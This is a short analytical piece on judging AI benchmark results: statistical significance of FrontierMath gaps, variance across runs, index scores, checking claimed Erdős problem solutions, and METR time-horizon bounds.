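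Comparing models on one fixed test is sound only if the conditions are also fixed. The figures for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Both models used Epoch AI's standard harness at maximum reasoning effort. The 13-point gap amounts to about six of the 43 problems. If Fable 5 solved everything that GPT-5.5 did and six more, the p-value is 0.03. If it solved seven that GPT-5.5 missed and missed one that GPT-5.5 solved, the p-value is 0.07. The published percentages don't show which of these happened, so it would help to have the result for each problem.

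Repeated runs show how much luck can matter. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs on the original Tier 4 test, and eight different problems in total, so it solved only four in both runs. A lead of one or two problems on a test like this therefore means very little.

Training on published solutions hadn't yet made the Erdős list easier by the end of October 2026. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's results page, the models tested so far had published training cutoffs no later than June, before anyone had solved any of the conjectures.

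A model that beats another on every test in one set may still lose on tests outside it. In mid-September, Epoch AI gave Astra 166 on its general index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. Astra also set a record of 170 on the mathematics version, but Fable 5.1 led on the software engineering version by 167 to 164. These scores favor Astra for mathematics and Fable 5.1 for programming, and Astra's two-point lead on the general index doesn't help with either choice.

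To confirm a first solution, someone has to check both the proof and the claim that the problem was open. According to SiliconANGLE, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The model had instead found solutions that were already in the literature. Lean would not have caught this, because it checks only whether a proof is valid.

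Once both checks are done, the claim is very secure, but its significance may still be unclear, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* says of the early AI solutions to Erdős problems. Bloom estimates that before he drew up his list, AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of the same calibre as those on it. After OpenAI announced its ten results, eWeek called for a list of this kind, on which every failure counts.

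The lower bound in the last row of the table requires one success and one reliable human time. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the Mythos Preview result this way, as the completion of some tasks that would take skilled people roughly 16 hours. This claim is weaker than a 16-hour time horizon, which means succeeding on about half of such tasks, and it doesn't require fitting a curve or estimating a slope. But the task must not be divisible into many short ones, and a person must actually have been timed on it.

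To show growth, one needs both a success by a later model and an upper bound on what an earlier model could do, which comes from the earlier model's failures. The interval for GPT-4's horizon ends at 6.9 minutes because GPT-4 failed so many of the longer tasks. If METR had published only its models' successes, as companies tend to do with open problems, Mythos Preview's results would still be impressive, but nobody could tell whether its horizon was ten or a thousand times as long as GPT-4's.
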